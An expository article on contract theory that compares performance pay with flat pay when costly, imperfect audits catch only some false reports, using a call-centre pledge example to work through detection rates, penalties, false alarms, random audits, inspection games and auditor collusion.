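# Performance pay, flat pay and gaming when audits catch only some false reports

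## The contract, the agent and the audit

Performance pay rises with the results a worker reports, while flat pay stays the same regardless. Economists study the choice between them in contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with agreements between people who have different information. The choice gets difficult when the employer can't easily tell real results from invented ones.

For example, a charity might hire people to phone possible donors, and pay them a wage plus a bonus for each pledge they report. Donors don't pay over the phone. They promise to give, and the charity posts them an envelope. An envelope that never comes back is weak evidence that the caller made up the pledge, since many people forget their promise or change their minds. So the charity rings some of the donors to ask whether they really pledged. It doesn't ring them all because call-backs take staff time,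 and a call-back doesn't always settle the matter because a donor may be out or may say yes out of politeness. A caller who makes up a pledge therefore risks losing the bonus and perhaps the job, but also has a fair chance of keeping the money.

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) experimentally varied checks of this kind on employees at real telephone call centres. They were testing what they call the "rational cheater" model, in which employees foresee the consequences of cheating and cheat whenever they would gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the employees behaved as the model predicts.

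In contract theory terms, the charity is the principal, who pays for the work, and the caller is the agent, who does the work and knows more about it. Gaming means raising the measured result without raising the true one. The form at issue here is misreporting, in which the agent claims a success that didn't happen.

Most of the theory goes back to three papers. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats offences such as burglary and tax evasion as choices. People commit them when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere, so both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment matter. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) works out how pay should depend on results when only the worker knows how hard he worked. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies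 the case in which only one party knows the result unless someone pays for an audit.

### What the principal cannot see

Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005) describes a game of asymmetric information as one in which one player knows something that another does not. The charity does not know how hard its callers work, what the true results of their calls are or how good each caller is, and each of these gaps causes a different kind of problem.

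Effort is the hidden action. The charity can't tell whether a caller is patient with a hesitant donor or gives up at the first excuse. Under flat pay both callers earn the same, which is the usual reason for paying by results. But results also depend on luck, and in Holmstrom's model the agent chooses his action before knowing what the luck will be. Tying pay to results therefore makes his income vary for reasons outside his control, and an agent who dislikes risk must be compensated for bearing it. Holmstrom's example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner sees only the running time. In the numerical solution, under the best contract the owner can write, the repairman puts in half the effort he would if the owner could watch him work.

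Nobody lies in that model, because the owner and the repairman both see how long the machine ran. The charity's callers know whether a donor said yes, but the charity knows only what they report. This hidden outcome makes misreporting possible.

A short result in Townsend's paper explains why audits matter so much here. He considers a firm that owes money to an investor and is the only one that knows how well its project did, unless it pays for verification. He shows that wherever the contract provides for no verification, the payment has to be constant, because otherwise the firm would announce whichever result led to the smallest payment. The same reasoning applies to the charity. If it never rang donors to check, and faking a pledge took no effort or money, callers who cared only about money would report a pledge on every call, and the bonus would become a flat wage. A bonus can reward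 real pledges only if fake ones might be exposed, if faking them takes effort or money, or if callers are reluctant to do it.

The two cases differ in which reports need checking. Townsend's firm gains by reporting low earnings, so under the best contract in his basic model it pays a fixed sum, as on a bond, and is checked only when it says it can't pay. A caller gains by claiming success, so the charity should use its call-backs to check reported pledges and can take a caller's word when she says a donor refused.

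The remaining element is the caller's ability, which is the hidden type. Some callers are better on the telephone than others, and they know this when they are hired, but the charity doesn't. An agent's productivity type is how likely the agent is to succeed, which the agent knows and the principal does not. This causes trouble before any work begins, because agents with different chances of success will judge the same contract differently, and the best of them may turn down flat pay that suits the rest.

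A change in pay can thus affect real performance in two ways. It can change what a given agent does (the incentive effect) and which agents accept the contract (the selection effect). It can also lead to more false reports. Suppose the charity introduces a bonus and reported pledges rise by a fifth. Harder work, better recruits or invented pledges could each explain the rise, and the charity can't tell which from the total alone.

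### The terms of the contract

The agent gets a salary, *s*, whatever the agent reports, and a bonus, *b*, for a reported success. Flat pay is the special case in which *b* is zero.

The audit rate, *a*, is the share of reports that the principal checks. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a check of a false report exposes it. People often run these together, and a principal who boasts of auditing half of all claims may be catching far fewer than half of the false ones. What a liar has to fear is the catch probability, the chance that the principal catches a given false report:

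*p* = *a* × *d*

An agent who considers only probabilities and money has no reason to care how *p* comes about. She faces the same risk from a charity that phones 30% of donors and always learns the truth as from one that phones every donor and learns the truth 30% of the time. The two audits cost the charity different amounts, though. In his work on law enforcement, Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given that catching offenders costs money. A principal who pays for audits faces a version of the same question.

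A single number for *p* is a simplification. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) also has an agent who risks a fine if caught lying, but the chance of being caught depends on both the truth and the report. With a GPS logger, for instance, it depends on the distance between the true and reported locations. One number is enough for the caller because a pledge is either real or not, but it would not be enough for someone who reports hours worked and can pad them by a little or a lot.

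A check can also make a true report look false, as when a donor who did pledge denies it when the charity rings. The false alarm probability, *f*, is the chance that the principal wrongly judges a true report to be false. Like *p*, it applies to each report rather than each check, so it already accounts for unaudited reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) shows how easily false alarms arise when agents state how competent they are and a test checks the claim. Even if a noisy test score is right on average, it will sometimes fall below the agent's true level, so a rule that punishes anyone who scores below their claim will sometimes punish agents who told the truth. A severe penalty therefore harms honest agents only if *f* is positive.

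The penalty, *F*, is what an agent judged to have lied loses beyond the bonus. It might be a deposit, or a position the agent would otherwise have kept. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a study of how to combine costly audits with fines, gives two real examples. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. Virginia makes a driver who dodges a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. Both amounts include handing back the gain, so *F* is four to nine times the turnover for the exporter, if the turnover is counted as the gain, and at most $100 for the driver. The Chinese fine grows with the offence, while the Virginian fee is capped however large the unpaid toll is. A forfeited deposit is more like the Virginian fee, because it doesn't rise when the principal raises the bonus.

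False alarms are one reason not to set *F* enormously high and audit almost nobody. Another is limited liability, a cap on what the agent can be made to pay or lose. A charity couldn't collect a million-dollar fine from a student caller, for example. Holmstrom includes such a limit in his model and remarks that it is also natural in practice, since the agent's wealth sets a lower bound on pay.

Finally, the contract must be worth at least as much to the agent as her best alternative. This requirement is called the participation constraint. In Holmstrom's model it is a minimum level of expected utility, set by a market or by negotiation. The constraint also limits penalties, because an honest agent who expects to be penalized for an occasional false alarm will value the contract less.

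### The order of events

The principal offers a contract that states the salary, the bonus, the audit rate and the penalty. The agent accepts or refuses. If she accepts, she does the work, sees the result and makes her report. The principal then audits some of the reports. Finally, the agent receives what the contract promises, unless an audit has found her report false, in which case she loses the bonus and pays the penalty.

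The agent knows her productivity when she decides whether to sign, so the contract can influence who signs. She also knows the result when she reports it, so any false report is deliberate. If the contract covers only one call, a lie is therefore worth the same to a gifted caller and a poor one who have both just failed to get a pledge, though the poor caller faces that temptation more often.

The agent reports first, then the principal audits, then the principal pays. This order lets the principal direct checks at the claims that cost money. It also lets the principal withhold a bonus instead of trying to recover it, which is useful when the agent has little else to lose.

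The principal announces an audit rate at the start but carries out the audits near the end, when skipping them would save money, so it may audit less than promised. Townsend's contract fixes in advance when verification will happen. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* considers both this arrangement and one where the principal chooses the audit probabilities after seeing the agents' reports. For now, we assume that the principal audits as often as promised.

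### A running example

This example uses invented numbers. Each contract covers one attempt at a task, which either succeeds or fails. A productive agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and could earn the equivalent of 14 elsewhere. A less productive agent succeeds with probability 0.4 and could earn the equivalent of 7 elsewhere. Only the agent, not the principal, knows which kind she is.

The principal audits half of all reported successes, and an audit exposes a false report 60% of the time. So *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.6 and their product, *p*, is 0.3. If a hundred agents failed and all of them claimed success, the principal would audit fifty of the claims and expose thirty. The other seventy agents would collect the bonus, twenty after passing an audit and fifty without facing one.

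The penalty is 20. Inventing a success also lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whether or not the principal catches her, which could represent the effort of faking a record or discomfort at lying. The starting case has no false alarms. Agents are risk-neutral, so they care only about their expected payoff.

Effort is fixed in this example, so the productive agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and the less productive agent with probability 0.4, however large the bonus. This leaves out the best-known argument for performance pay, that it makes people work harder, so any advantage the example shows for a bonus has to come from selection. It also means that the less productive agent is tempted to make a false report more often, since she fails in six attempts out of ten and the productive agent fails in only one.

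The principal still has to choose *s* and *b*. Whatever the choice, an agent who has accepted the contract ends up with one of these amounts:

| True result | Report | Audit | Agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Finds nothing wrong, or doesn't happen | *s* + *b* |
| Failure | Failure | None | *s* |
| Failure | Success | Doesn't expose the lie (probability 0.7) | *s* + *b* − 1 |
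| Failure | Success | Exposes the lie (probability 0.3) | *s* − 21 |

An agent who has failed can take the second row for certain or gamble on the last two. The salary appears in all three rows, so it doesn't affect her decision. The bonus is the only number in that decision that the principal has yet to set.

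## When a false report pays

Suppose a caller has just failed to get a pledge. If she admits it, she gets *s*. If she reports a pledge anyway, she gets *s* + *b* with probability 1 − *p* and *s* − *F* with probability *p*, and inventing the pledge costs her *c*, which is 1 in the running example. The salary drops out, so her expected gain from lying is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pF* − *c*

An agent who goes by expected payoff lies when this is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for *b* gives the largest honest bonus, the highest bonus at which a failed agent still gains nothing by claiming success:

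largest honest bonus = (*pF* + *c*) / (1 − *p*)

In the running example, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6 and inventing the success costs 1, so a lie costs 7 on average. The liar keeps the bonus 70% of the time, so a bonus of 7 / 0.7 = 10 exactly offsets that cost, and any higher bonus makes lying profitable.

This limit depends heavily on how many claims the principal checks. If it audited one claim in six instead of one in two, *p* would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 and the limit would fall from 10 to 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33. If it audited every claim, *p* would be 0.6 and the limit would more than triple, from 10 to 32.5, because a higher *p* raises the expected penalty and also makes the liar less likely to keep the bonus. With no audits, the limit is *c*.

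The false alarm probability, *f*, doesn't appear in the formula because it applies only to true claims, and an agent who has failed can't make one.

### Paying more than the limit

If the principal offers a bonus of 14, a failed agent who lies gains 0.7 × 14 − 6 − 1 = 2.8, so every failed agent claims success and the reports contain no information. A hundred attempts by less productive agents now produce 100 claims and 50 audits, up from 40 claims and 20 audits. The principal exposes 18 of the 60 false claims and pays bonuses on the other 42, at a total cost of 588.

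The higher bonus also does less than it seems to for effort. What motivates an agent to succeed is the difference between what she gets if she succeeds and what she gets if she fails. An agent who succeeds and says so expects *s* + (1 − *f*)*b* − *fF*. An agent who fails and lies expects *s* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *pF* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(*p* − *f*)(*b* + *F*) + *c*

With no false alarms and a bonus of 14, this is 0.3 × 34 + 1 = 11.2. That is 2.8 less than the bonus, and the difference is what the agent can expect to make by failing and lying. Up to a bonus of 10, each extra unit of bonus adds a full unit to the motive to succeed. Beyond 10 it adds only *p*, or 0.3 of a unit, because failed agents who get away with a lie also collect the bonus. To give callers a motive worth 14, the charity would have to offer a bonus of about 23.3.

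The term (*p* − *f*) matters more as audits get worse. If *f* were as high as *p*, the audits would reject true claims as often as false ones. Once agents lie, a larger bonus would then give them no extra reason to succeed, and their only reason to prefer real success would be to avoid the cost *c* of producing a fake.

### Detection multiplied by the stake

A little rearranging turns the condition for honesty into

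*p*(*b* + *F*) ≥ *b* − *c*

The right-hand side is what a lie would earn if nobody checked. The left-hand side is the probability of being caught times everything a caught liar loses, which includes both the bonus and the penalty. At a bonus of 10 in the running example, both sides equal 9.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, arrive at the same kind of inequality in strategic classification, the study of how to score people, such as loan applicants, who adjust what they submit to suit the score. In one example, an applicant falls short of the lender's threshold and can close the gap by earning a credential, which costs her 0.6, inflating her income, which costs 0.3, or overstating her assets, which costs 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and getting caught is worth −1, so her stake is the difference, 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes,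 the risk adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, and overstating her assets has the lowest total cost, 0.3. If it detects 40%, the risk adds 0.8, both fakes cost at least 1, and she earns the credential.

The caller who has failed has no credential to earn, so her only honest option is to admit the failure. Otherwise the comparison is the same. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that detection and stake affect the agent's choice only through their product, as long as the chance of detection doesn't depend on how big the lie is. A 30% chance of losing 30 deters as well as a 3% chance of losing 300. So two institutions could apply the same scoring rule to similar people and get honest effort in one place and fakes in the other, only because they differ in how often they check and what they do to those they catch.

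### Rare audits and large penalties

If deterrence depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, a principal can save money by raising whichever is cheaper to raise. Catching people is expensive. Becker cites an estimate that seven major felonies cost the American public about $2,000 per arrest in 1965, and in his model a higher probability of conviction always costs more. A fine mostly moves money from one party to another, and *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, a handout for an Amherst College economics course, puts its social cost at about zero. The cheapest way to deter therefore seems to be to check almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on the few offenders who are caught. Economists associate this argument with Becker, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the resulting policy the "Becker corner".

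The table below shows what it would involve, in the running example, for the principal to keep reports honest with a bonus of 10. The last two columns assume that one in ten audits of a true claim wrongly rejects it.

| Share of claims audited | Catch probability *p* | Penalty needed | False alarm probability *f* | Loss to a wrongly accused agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 | 30 |
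| 5% | 0.03 | 290 | 0.005 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 2,990 | 0.0005 | 3,000 |

The bottom row cuts the cost of auditing by 99%, but it also requires the principal to demand 2,990 from a caller over a bonus of 10, which limited liability is likely to rule out. If the most an agent can lose is 20, auditing only 5% of claims reduces the largest bonus that keeps reports honest to 1.6 / 0.97, or about 1.65. A cap on the penalty therefore sets a minimum audit rate. For a bonus of 10 and a cap of 20, that minimum is the 50% the principal started with.

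*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) uses a stricter form of limited liability, in which payments run only from the principal to the agent. The principal can at most withhold payment, which corresponds to a penalty of zero. In the running example, the largest bonus that keeps reports honest would then be about 1.43, and only 2.5 even if the principal audited every claim.

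They also describe a mirror image of the Becker corner that uses a reward instead of a penalty. The principal rarely inspects and pays only when an inspection finds the agent doing what it asked, but that payment is enormous. In theory, this gets the work done for barely more, on average, than it costs the agent to do it. Ezra and colleagues exclude such contracts because they rely on agents accepting a payment that almost never comes. The same doubt applies to huge penalties, since both schemes assume that people treat a tiny chance of an enormous sum as equivalent to a moderate chance of a moderate one, and they may not.

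Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment, and says that none of the prominent theories explains why. The pay contract may supply a small part of the explanation. Raising the detection probability *p* by a tenth, to 0.33, lifts the largest honest bonus from 10 to about 11.3, while raising the penalty *F* by a tenth, to 22, lifts it only to about 10.9. Detection has the larger effect because a liar who is caught loses the bonus as well as incurring the penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, since the difference shrinks as the penalty grows relative to the bonus.

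### What false alarms do to honest agents

Suppose the principal goes back to auditing half of all claims with a penalty of 20, and *f* is 0.05. An honest agent who claims a bonus of 10 has a 5% chance of losing the bonus and paying the penalty, a total loss of 30. The agent therefore loses an average of 1.5 per true claim, so a success is worth 8.5 instead of 10.

An agent bears this loss only when she succeeds. The productive agent succeeds nine times in ten and loses 1.35 per attempt on average, while the less productive agent loses 0.6. So under a system designed to catch liars, honest agents who do the job well lose the most, and the principal may have to pay them more to keep them.

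False alarms don't necessarily rule out huge penalties. The expected loss on a true claim is 1.5 in every row of the table, so a risk-neutral agent wouldn't care which row she was in. If false alarms come only from audits, auditing a tenth as often produces a tenth as many of them, which exactly offsets the tenfold loss from each one.

False alarms do count against the Becker corner in two other cases, when agents dislike risk and when false alarms don't fall along with audits. For an agent who dislikes risk, a one in two thousand chance of losing 3,000 for telling the truth is worse than a one in twenty chance of losing 30, and she will want compensation for the difference. In the second case, a clerical mix-up or an angry donor can discredit a real pledge even if the charity rings nobody. If *f* stayed at 0.05 while the penalty rose to 290, a caller who reported a real pledge would lose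 15 on average, which is more than the bonus, so she would do better to say that she had failed.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse a version of the first case in which the harm to a wrongly accused applicant grows faster than the stake. A firm that doesn't bear this harm still chooses the largest penalty it can and the least detection. A planner who counts the harm checks more and punishes less. When the harm grows with the square of the stake, the planner's best stake doesn't depend on how tempting the lie is, so the planner responds to a more tempting lie with more checking rather than harsher punishment. An employer is probably somewhere between the two. If good workers can leave, it pays for false accusations through higher wages; otherwise it has the same incentives as the firm.

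The same paper finds that, under a condition on how much deterrence is worth, accuracy peaks at the detection level just high enough to stop people from faking. Checks beyond that level deter no one else and only produce more false accusations. In the running example, that level is *p* = 0.3 for a bonus of 10. If every agent reasons as the condition assumes, nobody lies at that level, so every claim the audits reject is true. The principal then learns nothing from the audits it pays for, so it has an obvious reason to skip them.

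### Why audits should be random

In Townsend's basic model, the contract specifies in advance which reports the principal will verify, and the principal verifies every one of them. This is wasteful in the running example. With a bonus of 10, a catch probability of 0.3 is enough to keep reports honest. Auditing every claim would raise that probability to 0.6, so the principal would pay for twice as many audits as it needed.

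The charity also can't save the money by auditing a predictable half of the claims. Suppose it always rings donors whose surnames begin with A to M and never rings the rest. The catch probability is 0.6 for the first group, where callers would stay honest up to a bonus of 32.5, and zero for the second, where they would lie for any bonus above 1. Choosing donors at random would take the same number of calls and give every claim a catch probability of 0.3. With the predictable audit, callers can lie about half the donors without being caught. Lying about a donor is deterred only if the catch probability for that donor is high enough for the bonus, so a higher probability for other donors doesn't make up for a shortfall.

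Later in the same paper, Townsend introduces random verification and shows that it can make one party better off than under the best fixed rule without hurting the other. He calls this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme." *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) and *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) later studied models in which the principal chooses a probability of auditing each report.

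Random checks have the same advantage when the principal inspects work rather than reports. In an example from Ezra and colleagues, a success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can idle at no cost and succeed 10% of the time, make a moderate effort that costs 0.1 and succeed half the time, or make a full effort that costs 0.35 and always succeed. Checking for full effort costs the principal 0.1. Without inspections, the principal has to pay 0.5 per success to get full effort, and it keeps 0.5. If it always inspects, it can cut the payment to 0.35 and keep 0.55 after the cost of inspecting.

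With these numbers, the principal does best by inspecting one time in three and paying 0.375, which leaves it with about 0.592. (The random scheme in the paper pays only 0.35, at which the agent would do slightly better by idling.) The payment is a little higher than under constant inspection, but the principal saves two thirds of the inspection cost. Ezra and colleagues also show that the advantage of random over fixed inspection can be much larger, and that in some cases it grows in proportion to the number of actions open to the agent.

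### Bigger lies and more ways to lie

If an auditor is as likely to notice ten extra minutes as five extra hours, a worker who pads her hours faces the same risk however much she adds. The audit then affects only whether she pads at all, and only the effort of faking limits the amount.

If bigger lies are easier to spot, this separation no longer holds. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the audit then also affects how much people fake, and that they may prefer several small lies to one large one. Their proof uses a chance of detection that rises with the square of the lie's size. Suppose that padding one timesheet by two hours carries a 50% chance of detection. Padding it by one hour then carries a 12.5% chance, and padding two timesheets by an hour each carries about 23% in total, less than half the risk for the same two hours. A principal in this position needs to know how quickly the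 risk rises with the size of the lie. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations, auditing remained worthwhile under this kind of detection, and the benefit disappeared only when even large fakes escaped notice.

A similar problem arises when an agent can cheat in more than one way. A caller might invent a pledge, or record a real $20 pledge as $100. If the charity only asks donors whether they pledged, it may stop the first kind of lie but get more of the second. The caller stays honest only if both lies are unprofitable, so checking for one is more useful when the charity also checks for the other.

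This makes it hard to decide where to send a limited number of auditors. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when the principal has a fixed inspection budget and agents have different but overlapping ways to cheat, finding the allocation that deters the most gaming is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The difficulty goes away if the principal can buy as much inspection as it likes at a constant price and only wants to deter gaming, because it no longer has to choose which combinations of checks to give up.

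### What call-centre employees did

An agent can't observe *p* directly, so she acts on what she believes it to be. Secret audits therefore deter false reports only as much as agents suspect them. Experimenters can test the condition by changing how much checking employees seem to face while keeping pay the same.

In a call-centre experiment, Nagin and colleagues varied the apparent rate of checking for employees whose pay depended on the results they reported. Some employees cheated more when the rate fell far enough and less when it rose again, as the condition for lying predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the changes at all.

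The theory allows for such people if *c* varies from person to person. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 20, a failed agent lies if her *c* is below 10 − 30*p*. That threshold is 1 at a catch probability of 0.3 and 7 at 0.1, so cutting the audits changes the behaviour of people whose *c* is between 1 and 7. Someone whose *c* is above 10 stays honest even if nobody ever checks, and someone whose *c* is close to zero lies at either rate. An employee who doesn't respond to the cut therefore isn't necessarily honest, since she may lie at either rate or may not have noticed that the checking had changed.

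Nagin and colleagues found that these differences were related to how employees rated their general treatment by the employer. People who feel well treated may find cheating more unpleasant, which would mean that *c* depends partly on how the employer treats them. But the experiment varied checking rather than treatment, so the link could have another cause. For example, some people may be inclined both to cheat less and to complain less.

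If the reading is right, heavier auditing could backfire. An agent whose *c* is 4 stays honest up to a bonus of about 14.3 when the catch probability *p* is 0.3. If the principal raises *p* to 0.35 and she resents it enough that her *c* drops to 1, her limit falls to about 12.3. She would now gain by lying at a bonus of 13, which previously kept her honest. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly small change in attitude can outweigh a real increase in detection.

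How much gaming a principal should tolerate also depends on how much people differ. If all agents are alike, a bonus tempts either all of them to game it or none, but when they differ, each extra audit costs money and deters only a few more people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a population in which people differ in how much they would lose if caught. Raising a uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose first, and when audits are expensive, the best rate often leaves some people gaming. A charity that still finds a few invented pledges may therefore be auditing the right amount.

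## Whether the auditor will audit

At a bonus of 10, a promise to audit half of all claims keeps callers honest, so the audits find no false claims. If each audit costs 1.5, the charity spends 30 to audit 20 of the 40 claims that less productive callers make in a hundred attempts. It could save that money by cancelling the audits once the reports are in.

The callers can anticipate this, so the promise to audit isn't credible. Crescenzi (2013), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification*, describes the same problem for someone who finances a project and can audit its results. The standard approach is to assume that the principal can commit to auditing anyway. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) states this assumption explicitly, and its results would change without it.

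### The inspection game

A principal that can't commit to audits in advance will audit a claim only if the audit is worth the money. Game theorists call this an inspection game. If callers never lie, the charity won't audit. If it never audits, every failed caller will lie, because inventing a pledge costs 1 and brings in 10. If they all lie, most claims from less productive callers are false and auditing is worth the money. But if the charity audits every claim, callers stop lying and the cycle starts again. In the only equilibrium, the charity audits some claims and callers lie after some failures, at rates that give neither side a reason to change.

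The callers' incentives determine the audit rate. Under the condition for lying, a failed caller is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly when *p* is 0.3, so the charity audits half of all claims.

The amount of lying depends on the charity's incentives. An audit costs 1.5 and exposes a false claim 60% of the time. If exposure only saves the charity the bonus of 10, auditing a false claim is worth 6 on average, so the charity breaks even when 25% of claims are false. If the charity also collects the penalty of 20, auditing a false claim is worth 18 on average, and it breaks even when about 8.3% are false.

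Less productive callers must lie after about 22% of their failures for a quarter of claims to be false. A hundred attempts then produce about 53 claims, 13 of them false, and the charity spends 533 on bonuses and audits. If it could commit to an audit rate in advance, it would spend 430. It audits half of all claims in both cases, but in the second, its commitment to keep auditing half even if all callers are honest deters them from lying.

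*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods. It finds the same advantage, called "inspector leadership". If the inspector can commit to the random strategy it would have used anyway, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

In the running example, the charity should promise slightly more than 50%, since at exactly 50% a failed caller has no reason to prefer honesty. The difference can be large if indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the principal, as *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes. In one of the paper's examples, the principal's payoff is 0.25 at the threshold audit rate and almost 1.875 just above it. No audit rate is optimal there, because the principal could always do better by moving a little closer to the threshold.

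The game also implies that if a charity employed only productive callers and recovered only the bonus from an audit, its callers would lie after every failure. Even then, at most 10% of claims would be false. An audit would save 0.6 on average and cost 1.5, so the charity would never audit.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce lying

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argues that people who expect larger penalties to reduce crime overlook that the police can respond to how many people break the law. They treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella. He calls this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island. In his example of drivers and traffic police, a larger fine doesn't change how often drivers speed, but the police enforce the limit less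 often.

The running example gives the same result when an audit recovers only the bonus:

| Penalty | Share of claims audited | False claims if an audit recovers only the bonus | False claims if it also collects the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 25% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 290 | 5% | 25% | 0.8% |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 50 would make callers lie less if the charity kept auditing half of all claims. But fewer audits would then find a lie, so the charity audits less, until callers are again indifferent between lying and reporting honestly. The charity saves no money, because per hundred attempts by less productive callers, it spends 20 less on audits and pays 20 more in bonuses to liars it fails to catch.

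Tsebelis extends the argument to policies that make obeying the law more attractive, and the argument applies equally to callers who dislike lying. If better treatment raised the cost of inventing a pledge from 1 to 4, the charity would audit a third of claims instead of half, and a quarter of claims would still be false.

The share of false claims changes only when the value of an audit to the principal changes. Halving the cost of an audit would halve that share to 12.5%. A larger bonus also reduces it, because catching a false claim then saves the charity more. At a bonus of 14, the charity audits about 64% of claims and about 18% are false. If it had committed to auditing half of claims, the same bonus would have made every failed caller lie. Crescenzi finds a related effect in lending, where a lender who can't commit to checking makes a larger loan because the size of the loan can serve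 as a commitment device.

Tsebelis's result holds only if the penalty is large enough for audits to deter violations at all. In the running example, callers would lie at any penalty below 5 even if the charity audited every claim. The result also requires that both sides have time to adjust, and Tsebelis accepts that a larger penalty may well reduce violations in the short run.

The most contested assumption is that the penalty doesn't affect the inspector's payoff. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, point out that a tax agency collects the fines it imposes. In the tax game they analyse, the equilibrium probability of evasion equals the cost of an audit divided by the total tax and fine it recovers, so a larger fine reduces evasion. The last column of the table shows the same effect. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, used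 empirical findings to rebuild the payoffs of Tsebelis's game and also concluded that severity may affect offending.

Chiarini and Marzano also doubt that people randomise, since someone who is indifferent has no reason to choose the exact proportions the equilibrium requires. They prefer to read those proportions as describing a population whose members differ slightly in ways others can't see. On that reading, a lying rate of 22% could mean that some callers always lie after a failure and the rest never do.

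Laboratory evidence supports part of Tsebelis's argument. According to a brief review of the experiments in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher penalties reduce inspection, but offenders respond to them more than the equilibrium predicts. A charity that raised its penalty might therefore get some lasting deterrence as well as fewer audits.

### Ways to make the promise credible

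The simplest remedy is a rule that the principal can't quietly drop. *Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without good reason. The hospital does better by committing to an audit strategy that employees know than it does in any equilibrium without commitment. Publishing the strategy isn't enough, though, because someone has to notice if the hospital stops following it.

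A principal that deals with many agents over time may audit as promised because it wants to protect its reputation. If the charity skips its audits, it saves 30 on the current hundred attempts, but if callers find out and stop believing its promises, it spends 103 more on every later hundred. Unless it cares very little about the future, it should keep auditing. This incentive works only if callers can tell whether the audits took place, which is hard when the callers are honest and the charity has no false reports to expose.

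The charity could also pay an outside firm for each call-back, and would then save nothing by skipping a call it had already paid for. But the firm could avoid the work by calling nobody and reporting that every pledge was real, which is also what honest audits would show if the callers were honest. The charity would have to check the firm's work, perhaps by including a few pledges it knows to be false.

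Paying auditors for the fraud they find gives them a reason to look. If an audit costs the auditor 1.5 and each false claim exposed earns it 10, the auditor breaks even when 25% of claims are false. A reward of 30 lowers that break-even rate to 8.3%, and a reward of 100 lowers it to 2.5%. No reward can lower it to zero, because an auditor paid only for finding fraud has no reason to audit when no claims are false.

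Such an auditor shouldn't set the audit rate either. If it commits to auditing just under half of all claims, every failed caller lies and, at a reward of 10, the auditor makes about 105 per hundred attempts by less productive callers. If it audits slightly more than half, nobody lies and it loses about 30. Luciano Andreozzi reached a similarly awkward conclusion in his 2004 article on the inspection game, *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*.

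A separate auditor can also collude with the agent. An exposed liar loses 30 in bonus and penalty, so she would pay up to 30 to keep the auditor quiet. If the auditor earns only 10 for reporting her, a bribe of 20 leaves them both better off. Raising the reward to 30 means no bribe can benefit both, but it also lets the auditor earn 30 by falsely accusing an honest caller. A larger penalty makes the problem worse because a liar would pay more for silence, up to 300 if the penalty is 290.

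Spengler (2012) analyses an inspection game in which someone can bribe an official, who may or may not return the favour. In that model, a higher penalty on the briber reduces bribes but makes officials so much more likely to return the favour that corrupt deals increase. A higher penalty on the official reduces corrupt deals. If the same holds for auditors, the charity should punish an auditor who takes a bribe more heavily than a caller who offers one.

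A principal may not need to commit to auditing if it has a good idea of which reports are false. Suppose the charity could recognise an invented pledge but had to ring the donor to prove it. It would always ring, since a call would cost 1.5 and save 6 on average. Anyone who lied would have a 0.6 probability of being caught, so nobody would lie, and the charity would have no audits to pay for.

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) uses this idea to compare two ways of overseeing company auditors in the United States. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the profession relied heavily on peer review. The act created a public inspection board, the PCAOB, for audits of public companies. In the model, peer reviewers get a private signal about whether an audit has failed and decide how hard to look after seeing it. Inspectors get no such signal but commit in advance to how hard they will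 look. Peer review is better only if the signal is informative enough, and higher checking costs favour inspection. Real reviewers and inspectors both have some expertise and some ability to commit, so the model can't settle which system works better in practice.

### When no contract is the best one

Rare inspections combined with enormous payments, the mirror image of the Becker corner, create a different problem for a principal that can commit to random checks. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study a buyer of AI-generated text who can't see whether the seller used a cheaper model than promised. The buyer gets a rough signal of quality for free and can pay for a closer inspection.

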